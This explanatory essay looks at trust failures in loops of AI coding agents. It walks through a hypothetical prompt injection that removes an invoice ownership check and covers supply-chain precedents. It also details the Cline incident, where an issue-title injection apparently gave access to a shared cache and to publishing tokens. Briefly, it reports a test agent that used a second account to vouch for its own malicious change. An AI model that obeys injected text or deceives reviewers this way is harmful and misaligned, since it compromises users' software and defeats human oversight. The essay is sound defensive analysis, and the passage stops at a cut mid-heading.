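# Feedback loops among AI agents that write, assign, approve and execute each other's tasks

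## How a task loop works and what independent review means

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as editing files, running programs or posting comments. Companies and individual programmers run agents in groups, most often to write software, and in some of these groups the agents also manage the work. A task loop is a cycle in which agents write, assign, approve and execute tasks, and the results lead to new tasks. For example, one agent decides what needs doing, another does it, a third judges the result and a fourth puts it into use. The first agent then decides what to do next based on the outcome, which may be a changed program or a note about something odd found along the way.

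A task loop is meant to save human attention, so it also removes points at which a person would have looked at the work. An attacker, a false input or another agent can steer one agent's choice away from what the people in charge want. Later agents may well build on this manipulated decision, because each starts from what the previous one handed over. How far the effects spread depends largely on whether any later step includes a check that the manipulation has not already affected.

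### The four steps

Writing a task means turning a goal, complaint or observation into a description of work to be done. Assigning it means choosing an agent to do it, along with a set of tools and credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act under an account). Approving means recording a decision that an action may go ahead. A system that holds the action until that record exists has an approval gate. Executing a task means carrying it out.

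In software, execution has two steps, one before approval and one after. A coding agent first makes a change in a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, which proposes the change for others to review. After approval, merging the pull request adds the change to the shared code.

Agents ran nearly the whole task loop in one internal project at OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines of code that the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote in five months under a team of three engineers, later seven. An engineer described a task. Codex wrote the change, reviewed it, asked other agents for further reviews and revised it until all the reviewing agents approved. People could review a pull request but didn't have to, and the agents often merged their own. Background agents then scanned the repository for stale documentation and departures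 from the team's coding rules, and opened new pull requests with fixes. Most of these fixes took less than a minute to review and were merged automatically. People still set the priorities and checked the outcomes.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built an experimental swarm of agents in which the results of finished tasks can lead to new ones. As Lin explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* in February 2026, a worker agent that finishes a task writes a handoff describing what it did and any concerns, deviations and findings. The planner agent that requested the task receives the handoff as a message and can issue new tasks in response, even if it had considered its own work done. Errors in a worker's report can therefore carry into the next round of planning.

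### One request, followed twice

Suppose a customer of a small invoicing service reports that exported invoices show the day and month in the wrong order. A planner reads the request and the repository, writes a task ("use the customer's regional date setting in the invoice export") and assigns it to a coder. The coder changes one function, adds a test and opens a pull request with a short description. A reviewer compares the description with the changed lines, finds that they match and approves the pull request. A merging agent confirms that an approval exists and the tests pass, then merges the change. The coder mentions in its handoff that the receipts page uses the same old date function. The planner reads this and writes a second task, which benefits everyone although no person requested it, and the loop starts again.

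The customer's request could include one more sentence, falsely claiming that the export no longer needs to check whether an invoice belongs to the person asking for it, because the login service already does that. Without the check, any customer could export any other customer's invoices.

| Agent | What it sees | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The full request and the invoicing code | That the login service does the check; the code for that service sits in another repository |
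| Coder | A task with two parts: correct the dates, remove a redundant check | That the planner had grounds for calling the check redundant |
| Reviewer | The task, the description and the changed lines | That the task itself is right, since its job is to compare the change with the task |
| Merging agent | One approval and a set of passing tests | That the approval covered the claim, and that the coder was right to delete the test for the old check |

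The customer's claim seems more authoritative at every handover. It becomes an instruction in the planner's task, then the reason for the change in the pull request, and by the merge it has been approved. Four agents have handled it, but the only evidence for it is still one line from one customer. The handoff makes the problem worse because the coder reports that the receipts page contains the same "redundant" check, and the planner writes a task to remove that one too.

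Any of the four agents could have stopped this by reading the login service's code. To do so, an agent would need access to something the request did not supply, and a job that includes asking whether the task should exist. At least in Cursor's experience, agents don't ask this by default. Lin writes that they follow their instructions strictly and do not override them, "even if they're bad". Supply-chain attacks exploit a similar readiness to accept what comes through a trusted supplier, tool or update.

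### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The false sentence in the example is a factual claim, but an attacker can also write an order. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this variety indirect prompt injection.

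The title compares the attack with an older one on databases, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely, because a database can treat input as data and never as a command. A language model has no such division, since it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that the problem may never be fully fixed. Filters for known attack phrases do little, because an attacker can reword an attack without limit.

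The false sentence would be even harder to filter, because it doesn't look like an order and a customer's request is a normal place for claims about the software. Once the planner turns it into a task, it becomes a real instruction from an agent authorized to give one.

In either case, the attacker gains the use of someone else's permissions. In computer security, a component that is led to misuse its authority by one with less authority is called a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory and had special permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which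 was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

Each part had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler acting on two sources of authority, its own and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would write its debugging output only through a capability supplied by the user, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply one for it.

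In the invoicing example, the merging agent has the same role as Hardy's compiler. The customer cannot merge anything, but the customer's sentence ends up directing an agent that can. Hardy's remedy carries over only in part, because a model cannot reliably tell whose authority lies behind which words in its input. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends setting limits in ordinary code outside the model. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sound but hard to apply in a task loop, where the merging agent reads an approval of a change that implements a task that paraphrases the customer's words. Unless the system records where the task came from, the agent cannot tell whose privileges to drop to.

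### Separation of duties

The older answer to misplaced trust is to involve a second party, as in separation of duties, the rule that no single actor may complete all the steps of a sensitive action. One of its roots is a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which mentions a file that changes only if two users agree. The survey's design principles include separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys. Once the keys are held separately, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects, in the wording that Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*.

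Business accounting was the second source of the idea. In April 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, for the military's sake, and had neglected companies' main need, correct records. Their model rests on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting on the paper that October. A well-formed transaction changes data only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* illustrates separation of duties with a stockroom. If one person both enters new stock and checks stock out, that person can take goods and adjust both entries, so the company gives the two jobs to different people. The rule varies in strictness, and some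 versions bar people only from approving their own items.

Both traditions assume that the second party is independent in a way that a task loop may not provide. A second clerk has separate interests, so fraud requires a conspiracy. A second keyholder protects against deception only if the deceiver has to fool both keyholders. The reviewer in the invoicing example was formally a second keyholder, but the sentence that misled the planner also reached the reviewer, rewritten as a task, so no conspiracy was needed.

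### When a review is independent

A review is independent if the person or system doing it was not exposed to any manipulation that reached the author and does not share the author's errors. In a loop of agents, a review must meet four conditions to be independent.

The reviewer needs a separate identity, with an account and a credential that the author cannot use. Otherwise, a recorded approval doesn't show that a second party did anything. Small design choices can weaken this separation. *Caucus V1* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a home-built loop in which one agent implements a change and another reviews it, repeating until the reviewer approves or the loop reaches a limit. If the reviewing agent fails to post its review to the code-hosting site GitHub, the program that runs the loop can post it instead. This is a sensible fix for an unreliable agent, but it means that the posted review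 alone no longer proves who wrote it. Meiklejohn also says that the system trusts a reviewer's approval more than it probably should.

Separate inputs matter more in the invoicing case, because the reviewer has to see something that the requester did not supply. Many designs deliberately give every agent the same inputs. In early 2025 a team at Defra, the UK's environment and farming ministry, had three specialist agents analyse policy documents. Defra's *Agent swarms* reports that all three shared the full conversation history so that each could build on the others' findings. This is reasonable for pooling ideas, but it also means that a false statement early in the conversation reaches every agent. The independent check in that project was the person who approved the analysis or sent it back.

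In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* described a Cursor swarm in which some reviewers saw a worker's full transcript, some saw only its output, and some saw only the codebase. No single view caught everything, and combining them worked better than using any one alone. But the agents also wrote a shared notebook, which the system gave to every agent at the start of its work. A mistaken entry there would reach every reviewer, however different their other inputs.

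Reviewers' errors also need to be independent, because two copies of one model can read different material and still miss the same thing. If two reviewers each miss a bad change with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, two reviewers with uncorrelated misses let through 1% of bad changes. At a correlation of 0.5 they let through 5.5%, and at 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. An attacker will also look for the cases in which both fail, so the average correlation probably understates the risk from an attack. Cursor ran some reviewers on different models for this reason, and Lin suspects that the stacked reviews did much to keep quality up, but the new swarm differed from the old one in many other ways, and he reports no run without the reviews.

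Finally, the reviewed party must have no power over the reviewer. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user can access a file, one must also ask whether the user can change the list of who has access, then whether the user can change who may change that list, and so on. The same questions apply to the tests and settings that decide which changes pass. In the OpenAI project, agents wrote those too. Lopopolo lists tests, the configuration of the automated checks, review comments and the scripts that manage the repository among the things Codex produced. Nothing in his account suggests that an agent weakened a check to get a change through. But if an author can edit a check, the check's independence depends on the rules for editing it.

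The best example of an independent check in these projects is the test suite Cursor used to grade its July swarm, which had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. The suite contains millions of queries whose correct answers are known. The agents had no internet access and did not know the suite existed, so they could neither tailor their code to it nor alter it. Most work has no such answer key, so people rely on reviewers instead.

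### How two public systems handle approval

Hundreds of agents in Cursor's swarm wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in close to a week. Fortune (2026) described the swarm's planners, workers and judges as something like a software team. As Lin described the system in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the judge decided only whether another cycle should start. Workers pushed their changes to one shared branch, and Lin mentions no approval of individual changes. Cursor had at first built an approval gate, an agent called the integrator that controlled quality, but removed it after it became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. In a later version, Cursor also removed the judge to keep the system simple.

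Lin gives an argument for this. When Cursor required every change to be fully correct, one small error could stall the whole swarm as many agents tried to fix it. When Cursor tolerated some errors, other agents repaired them soon after they appeared, and the error rate stayed low and steady. That is plausible for errors that cause failures, since some agent will notice a program that does not compile. But the missing ownership check in the invoicing example causes no failure, so no later agent has a reason to go back to it. The stacked reviews of July might catch such a change, but Lin does not say whether a reviewer's objection could block it.

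The standard design of Gas Town (2026), an open-source system by the programmer Steve Yegge, requires agents' changes to pass checks before they are merged. An agent called the Mayor breaks a goal into tasks and assigns them to worker agents, called polecats. Polecats submit their changes to a merge queue, the Refinery, instead of pushing them to the main branch. The Refinery combines the waiting changes, runs the configured checks and merges the batch if it passes. If the batch fails, the Refinery isolates the faulty change and either fixes it or reassigns it as a task.

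How much this gate checks depends on the settings. According to Gas Town's reference manual, the Refinery also reviews changes, but the test command is blank by default, and the queue skips testing when it is blank. The gate is also optional. Yegge's *Gas Town Emergency User Manual* explains that a user can have the Mayor, the agent that assigns the work, tell polecats to merge directly to the main branch, which bypasses the Refinery's review.

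In *Welcome to Gas City*, Yegge (2026) says he had moved all his own work from Gas Town to a successor by May. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Yegge adds that he only ever used Gas Town to build itself, and that after a model update it kept finding more to change in itself and never moved on to other work. The loop had become its own main source of tasks without any attacker being involved.

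Few organisations ran anything this autonomous until recently. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production use took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Using agents to review agents' code is more common. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in making review look like the problem.

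In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, so the 47% does not mean that nearly half of these organisations have dropped human review. How much those reviews catch is less clear, because 58% said that they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Kerner also reports a question about who is accountable for how code behaves in the full loop, in which one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In response, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it, although the approver in that scenario is an agent.

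## Software supply-chain attacks as a precedent

Programmers relied on long chains of tools and suppliers well before agents began to review each other's code. Nobody can check every link, so most people accept software from sources they know. Four supply-chain attacks between 1984 and 2025 exploited this trust, each at a point that has a counterpart in a task loop.

### A compiler that reinserts its own backdoor

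A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers usually build each new version of a compiler with an older one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how an attacker could exploit this.

Thompson changed the C compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a backdoor that accepted both the user's password and one Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this change, so he added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes into the new binary whenever it translated its own source code. An attacker compiles this altered source once, installs the binary as the official compiler and deletes both changes from the source. The source code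 of both programs is then clean, but the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to the login program and both changes to every new version of itself. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

He also tried it on colleagues at Bell Labs, but accounts differ on the result. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, first published in 2005, says that nobody ever detected the attack. According to thaliaarchi, in *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, someone in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. That person rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, a lower-level form of the program, and accidentally removed the backdoor. I expect the second account is right because it is more specific and even includes the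 bug that caused the growth. In both accounts, nobody found the backdoor by reading source code.

In a task loop, the nearest equivalent is the point where one round's results become the next round's starting material. Suppose the shared notebook of Cursor's swarm contained a false entry that the login service checks who owns an invoice, and agents copied the entry forward whenever they tidied the notebook. If people deleted the bad code that resulted, the next round of agents would write it again. The notebook is at least readable, unlike a binary, so a person who thought to look there could find the cause.

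### How a second compiler exposes the backdoor

Recompiling the compiler from its source code and checking whether the same binary results would not expose Thompson's backdoor, because his compiler reproduces itself exactly, including the backdoor. A better test, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different origin. Henry Spencer posted the idea in 1998. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) proved that it works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

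Let *A* be the suspect binary, *s* the source code that supposedly produced it, and *T* the second compiler. Write *c*(*s*, *X*) for the binary that results when compiler *X* translates *s*. In the common case where a compiler's makers build it from its own source code, the method runs as follows:

1. Compile *s* with *A* and check that *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*. This is a control. If it fails, some setting or input is affecting the build, and later comparisons will mean little.
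2. Compile *s* with *T*. Call the result *B*, so *B* = *c*(*s*, *T*).
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, and compare *c*(*s*, *B*) with *A*, bit for bit.

*B* and *A* will almost certainly contain different bits, because *T* and *A* come from different makers and translate code differently. But *B* should behave as *s* specifies. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. If *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, then *A* and *B* are translations of the same program and produce the same output from the same input, so *c*(*s*, *B*) = *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*.

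If *A* has a hidden backdoor, *B* does not inherit it, because *s* does not contain it and *A* is not used in steps 2 and 3. *B* therefore produces a clean compiler, which differs from *A*.

| Step | If *A* is honest | If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| *A* compiles *s* | *A* | *A*, because the backdoor reinserts itself |
| *T* compiles *s* | *B*, which behaves like *A* | *B*, which behaves like a clean compiler |
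| *B* compiles *s* | *A* again: the files match | A clean compiler: the files differ |

The method assumes that *T*, the computers and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect this compilation in the way *A*'s backdoor does. *T* can be slow, and can even contain backdoors aimed at other programs. Wheeler suggests choosing a compiler that shares no history with *A*, preferably an older one, since its makers could hardly have planned for a program that did not exist yet. *T* must also give every construct in *s* the meaning that *s* relies on, and any settings that affect the output must match. The compiler that *s* describes must be deterministic, always producing the same output from the same inputs, because even a timestamp in the file is enough to make the comparison fail.

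A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source code, but the source code itself may be harmful, so someone still has to read it for every release. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one version of the source and is gone from the next. By then the compiler built from the malicious version has infected its successor, and a reader who compares only the first and last versions will miss the attack. In a task loop, a planner's false note could similarly steer several tasks before another agent deletes it.

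Wheeler also considers why people shouldn't use *T* for everything. It may be too slow or lack features, but more importantly, attackers would then target it. When *T* is used as a separate check, an attacker has to subvert two compilers with different histories. The same reasoning applies to replacing a doubtful agent with a better one. The replacement may well make fewer mistakes, but the loop still depends on a single agent.

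### A build that did not match its source

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, software for monitoring and managing computer networks. Intruders entered the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

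SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that the intruders tampered with the automated build, the process that turns source code into the finished product, and left the source code repository alone. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped to investigate, describes a program that waited for an Orion build to start, swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended. A developer who inspected the repository before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

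Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the infected updates, which were available from late March to early June 2020. SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. GAO cites an official's count of nine federal agencies among the victims. An outside security firm found the first evidence of the attack in November.

In the SolarWinds attack, developers could review one version of a file while the build compiled another. A task loop could fail in a similar way between approval and execution. An agent might alter a pull request after a reviewer approves it but before the merge, or a deploying agent might run something other than the approved code. The system has to check that whatever runs is what the reviewer approved, because a stricter reviewer would not catch a change made after approval.

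SolarWinds adopted a remedy close to Wheeler's. Its *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) describes building each product in parallel in separate environments and comparing the builds' digests (short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes). Almost nobody has access to the validation environment, which has no internet connection. The company's investigative update mentions three environments with separate credentials, so that an intruder would have to repeat the attack in each.

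SolarWinds also gave its developers detailed control over what they build but "zero control over how those things are validated and secured". It rejected two popular build services, CircleCI and GitHub Actions, because they let developers' own configuration files define everything that happens during a build. In OpenAI's Codex project, agents wrote the configuration of the checks on their own work, which is the arrangement SolarWinds was trying to avoid. Separating developers from control of these checks is the SolarWinds lesson that transfers most directly to agents, because it doesn't require any two outputs to match.

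### A contributor who became an approver

Parallel builds do not help if their input files are already malicious, as in the attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Its longtime maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and worked largely alone. In October 2021, he received a harmless first patch from an account named Jia Tan.

Pressure on Collin began the following spring. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) quotes an account in which Jigar Kumar, a participant nobody had seen before, complained that Collin updated the software too slowly, and others with no history on the mailing list joined in. According to research!rsc's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by the programmer Russ Cox, someone named Dennis Ens asked in May 2022 whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for his slowness and said that Jia Tan,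 several of whose patches he had already accepted, "might have a bigger role in the future". In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer.

Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) reported. BTW Media cautions that the timeline does not prove that one person or group ran all these accounts. I think the pattern probably reflects coordination, but the approval process has the same weakness either way.

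Approval failed here because Jia Tan's earlier good patches had led the project to make their author an approver too. That ended the separation of duties, so Jia Tan did not need to forge an approval or slip past a reviewer. A task loop could reach the same state if its operators let agents with a good record merge their own changes. A good record is useful evidence of an author's competence, but much weaker evidence of how the author will behave later if the author can choose when to misbehave.

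Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the xz backdoor because remote logins on his test systems had slowed from about 0.3 seconds to 0.8. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that one part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release files, while most of it was in the repository, disguised as test data. Someone who read only the repository's ordinary code would have missed how the parts fitted together. Freund, who noted that he was not a security researcher, published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the infected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux.

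The strangers on the mailing list mattered because they appeared to be independent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test agent that used a second account to vouch for its own malicious change to an open-source project. A student read the change and exposed it, Reuters (2026) reported.

### A worm that used its victims' publishing rights

In September 2025 a worm (a program that spreads by itself) known as Shai-Hulud moved through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download packages of code. When someone installed an infected package, the worm ran and searched that person's machine for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing on npm, it published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. When other people installed those versions, the worm searched their machines for credentials in the same way. The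 US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that more than 500 packages were compromised.

SolarWinds' infected updates stopped at its customers, whereas many of the worm's victims were themselves suppliers and could pass it on. In a task loop, the comparable stage is execution, when an agent holds credentials and its results can create new tasks. An agent that follows an injected instruction might write a task for a second agent, which has access to a different repository and can write tasks for a third. Whether the attack keeps spreading or dies out depends on how many further agents each affected agent reaches on average.

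Narrower credentials reduce that number. If a worm steals a token that can publish only one package, it cannot use that token to infect the maintainer's other packages. Requiring a person to confirm each release also stops the worm from spreading on its own. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and announced shorter-lived tokens and stricter login requirements for publishing. Operators of agents can apply the same limits without judging whether any particular instruction is malicious.

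### Where the analogy holds

In all four attacks, the recipients accepted software because of its source, and it did come from that source. Programmers at Bell Labs used the installed compiler, SolarWinds' customers received a genuine SolarWinds update, Linux distributions took xz from an authorised maintainer, and npm's users installed versions published with valid credentials. A more careful check of the software's origin would have found nothing wrong.

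The reviewer in the invoicing example is in this position too, because its task really does come from the planner. Frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto record how software was produced, which makes tampering between steps harder, but a claim that was already false when the planner accepted it would still pass through with valid records.

The way people discovered the attacks is less encouraging for task loops. Ordinary reviews missed the attacks, which came to light through a one-byte increase in a file's size, a half-second delay and an outside firm's investigation. Hidden code can leave traces when it runs, but a missing check, like the one in the invoicing example, leaves none.

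### Where it weakens

Diverse double-compiling gives a clear answer because an honest compiler's output is fixed in advance. Agents' outputs vary between runs. Two honest agents, or the same agent twice, will usually write different code for the same task, so a difference says little about tampering. How much it says depends on the ratio

*P*(difference | tampering) / *P*(difference | no tampering).

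A deterministic build almost never produces different outputs unless something is wrong, so a single difference is strong evidence of a problem. If honest agents' changes differ 99 times in 100, a difference is at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as likely when an agent is dishonest, so it provides almost no evidence.

Removing the randomness would not solve this. Wheeler's two compilers can check each other because the definition of the programming language determines what the source code means. An instruction like "fix the invoice export" has no such definition, so two perfectly repeatable agents could still make different, reasonable choices. The correct judgement is that the ownership check is needed, but there is no reference copy of that judgement to compare, bit for bit, with the planner's.

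Some parts of a decision can still be checked by comparison. SolarWinds had a small version of this problem because it could not build identical Windows installers twice, so it compared the program files inside them, which it could reproduce. In a task loop, ordinary code can likewise check that the merged change is the approved one and that the tests are the ones people chose. A test against the login service can also show whether it checks ownership. These checks do not cover the judgement about whether the task should exist at all.

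Agents also differ from compilers in that plain text can persuade them. A comment in the source code cannot make *T* add a backdoor. An attacker would have to corrupt *T* beforehand, through its makers, which is why a second compiler adds so much protection. A second reviewing agent, however, reads the same pull request as the first, so one well-chosen passage may mislead both. People can be persuaded too, as the emails to Collin show. But Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, while an attacker can try many wordings on an agent in an afternoon and reuse the successful ones wherever the same model runs.

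In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Wheeler argues that this result does little to weaken his method, because the only input that matters is the compiler's source code, and two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to contain the same self-reproducing corruption by accident. Reviewing agents lack both protections, because they face an endless variety of inputs and an attacker can write some of them. For example, anyone could post an issue for the triage agent of Cline, a coding tool that attackers compromised in 2026.

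## Two repositories where a public triage agent could reach privileged automation

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install as a code editor extension or a command-line tool. The company behind it had counted five million installations by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its developers added another agent, Anthropic's Claude, to the project's own code repository to triage new issues, which are public bug reports or requests. Claude read each issue, looked into it and replied.

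The agent ran in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, called workflows. Any GitHub user could trigger Cline's triage workflow by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. The agent also had a shell, which let it run any command on the machine hosting the job. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Khan (2026) describes copying the repository and opening issues there with a prompt injection in the title. Claude ran his test code every time. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

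### From an issue title to the release process

The triage agent's permissions limited the harm it could do directly. It could read the code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code and had no credentials for publishing Cline. GitHub also discarded the machine after each run. However, the triage workflow shared a cache with the release process.

A cache stores files between workflow runs, such as the outside packages a program depends on, so that the next run doesn't have to download them. In GitHub Actions, every workflow on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even one that wasn't set up to use caching. Cline's nightly release workflow, which published a test version, loaded its packages from this cache. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could leave altered files where the nightly workflow would look for them, and that workflow would then run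 the attacker's code while it held Cline's publishing credentials.

GitHub does not let a workflow like Cline's overwrite cached files, but Khan had found a way to make GitHub discard the legitimate files first. A change in GitHub's storage policy in November 2025 had cut the time this took from up to a day to minutes. Cline added its triage agent a month later.

Anyone who stole Cline's credentials for nightly test releases could also publish production releases. Cline distributes its editor extension through the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Both stores issue credentials per publisher, and Cline published its test and production extensions under one publisher identity. The npm registry issues credentials per package, and Cline used one package for both versions of its command-line tool.

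Cline later told Khan that its production releases had required a maintainer's approval. That requirement applied only to the production workflow, but npm accepts a package from anyone with a valid token, so a token holder could bypass the workflow and publish to the same users without approval.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
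| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries again by email and by a message to Cline's chief executive; he receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue on Cline's repository with a prompt injection in the title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflows fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the triage workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
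| 10 February | An anonymous writer tells Khan they hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX; Khan passes this on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials and found no unauthorised release |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline |

Cline's reply of 11 February was wrong. While replacing its credentials two days earlier, it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one. Trying to use the old token after the anonymous email arrived would have shown that it still worked. Cline now requires such a test and has told Khan that it should have looked into his warning more carefully.

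People left a report unanswered for 39 days and then revoked the wrong token, and no agent was involved in either mistake. The triage agent probably gave the attacker a way in, but the attacker could still publish in mid-February because of an ordinary error in handling credentials.

### What is confirmed about the theft

Cline confirms that the triage workflow was vulnerable, that it shared a cache with the nightly release, and that someone published the package with a token Cline had failed to revoke. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), also attributes the package's release to an unauthorised party with a compromised token. Cline says only that an attacker could have used an issue title to reach the token, but it thanks Khan for identifying signs of compromise in its nightly workflows, which comes close to accepting that this happened. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0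 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

The best evidence about the route comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity with the help of an AI agent and recovered the deleted issue of 28 January. Its author had closed it after about five minutes and changed the title to "user error". The account's name looked almost identical to "github-actions", the name of GitHub's own automation. The injected text closely followed text from Khan's test copy, which had been public, so the attacker probably found the flaw by watching Khan's experiments. The issue appeared twelve days before Khan published, so his publication did not prompt it.

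Three days after the issue, the nightly workflows began to fail with a trace that Khan recognised. A public tool he had written to demonstrate cache attacks leaves this trace when something goes wrong. The anonymous email came next, and its claim about npm turned out to be true.

Together, this evidence makes the triage agent by far the most likely route. But the archive records only public events, so it shows that the issue existed and what its title contained, not what the agent did with it. Nothing public ties the account firmly to the anonymous writer or to the person who published the package. Khan calls the entry route "unclear" and only presumes that the publisher exploited the flaw he found. The Hacker News (2026), however, presents his attack path as "exactly what happened", and *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from Snyk, a security company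 that partners with Cline, also treats the question as settled. The evidence better supports the wording in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the workflow.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The same account had just tried a different attack on a test repository of the software company New Relic, which had invited such attempts. The package's contents fit this explanation but do not establish it.

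### Eight hours on npm

The unauthorised version was published at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. It matched the previous release except for a new version number and a short script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version just under eight hours later, after users had downloaded the unauthorised one about 4,000 times.

Security companies disagreed about the harm. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a post for the monitoring company StepSecurity, calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install secretly because it runs as a permanent background service with wide access to the machine. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low because the installation did not set up or start that service. If Plate is right, most of Likhith's concern does not apply to this incident. SafeDep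 points out that the same kind of script could still have installed a program that steals passwords.

Timing also limited the damage. Cline's credentials for the two extension stores were also valid until 9 February, and the anonymous writer claimed to have the one for OpenVSX. A malicious extension would have reached many more people, often through automatic updates. Cline compared every extension release from the period with its build records and found no unauthorised releases.

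Likhith reports that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the package 14 minutes after publication. Earlier releases had come from GitHub Actions with a signed record that linked each package to its source code and build. This one came from a user account and had no such record. The software's origin therefore revealed the attack, unlike in the SolarWinds and xz cases. npm still accepted the package because Cline had left the older, token-based publishing method enabled alongside the newer one. Cline has since eliminated its long-lived npm tokens, removed the triage agent and stopped using the cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials.

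*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described a similar path from an issue-labelling agent, through a shared cache, towards the release of OpenAI's Codex.

### A comment that counted as a maintainer's command

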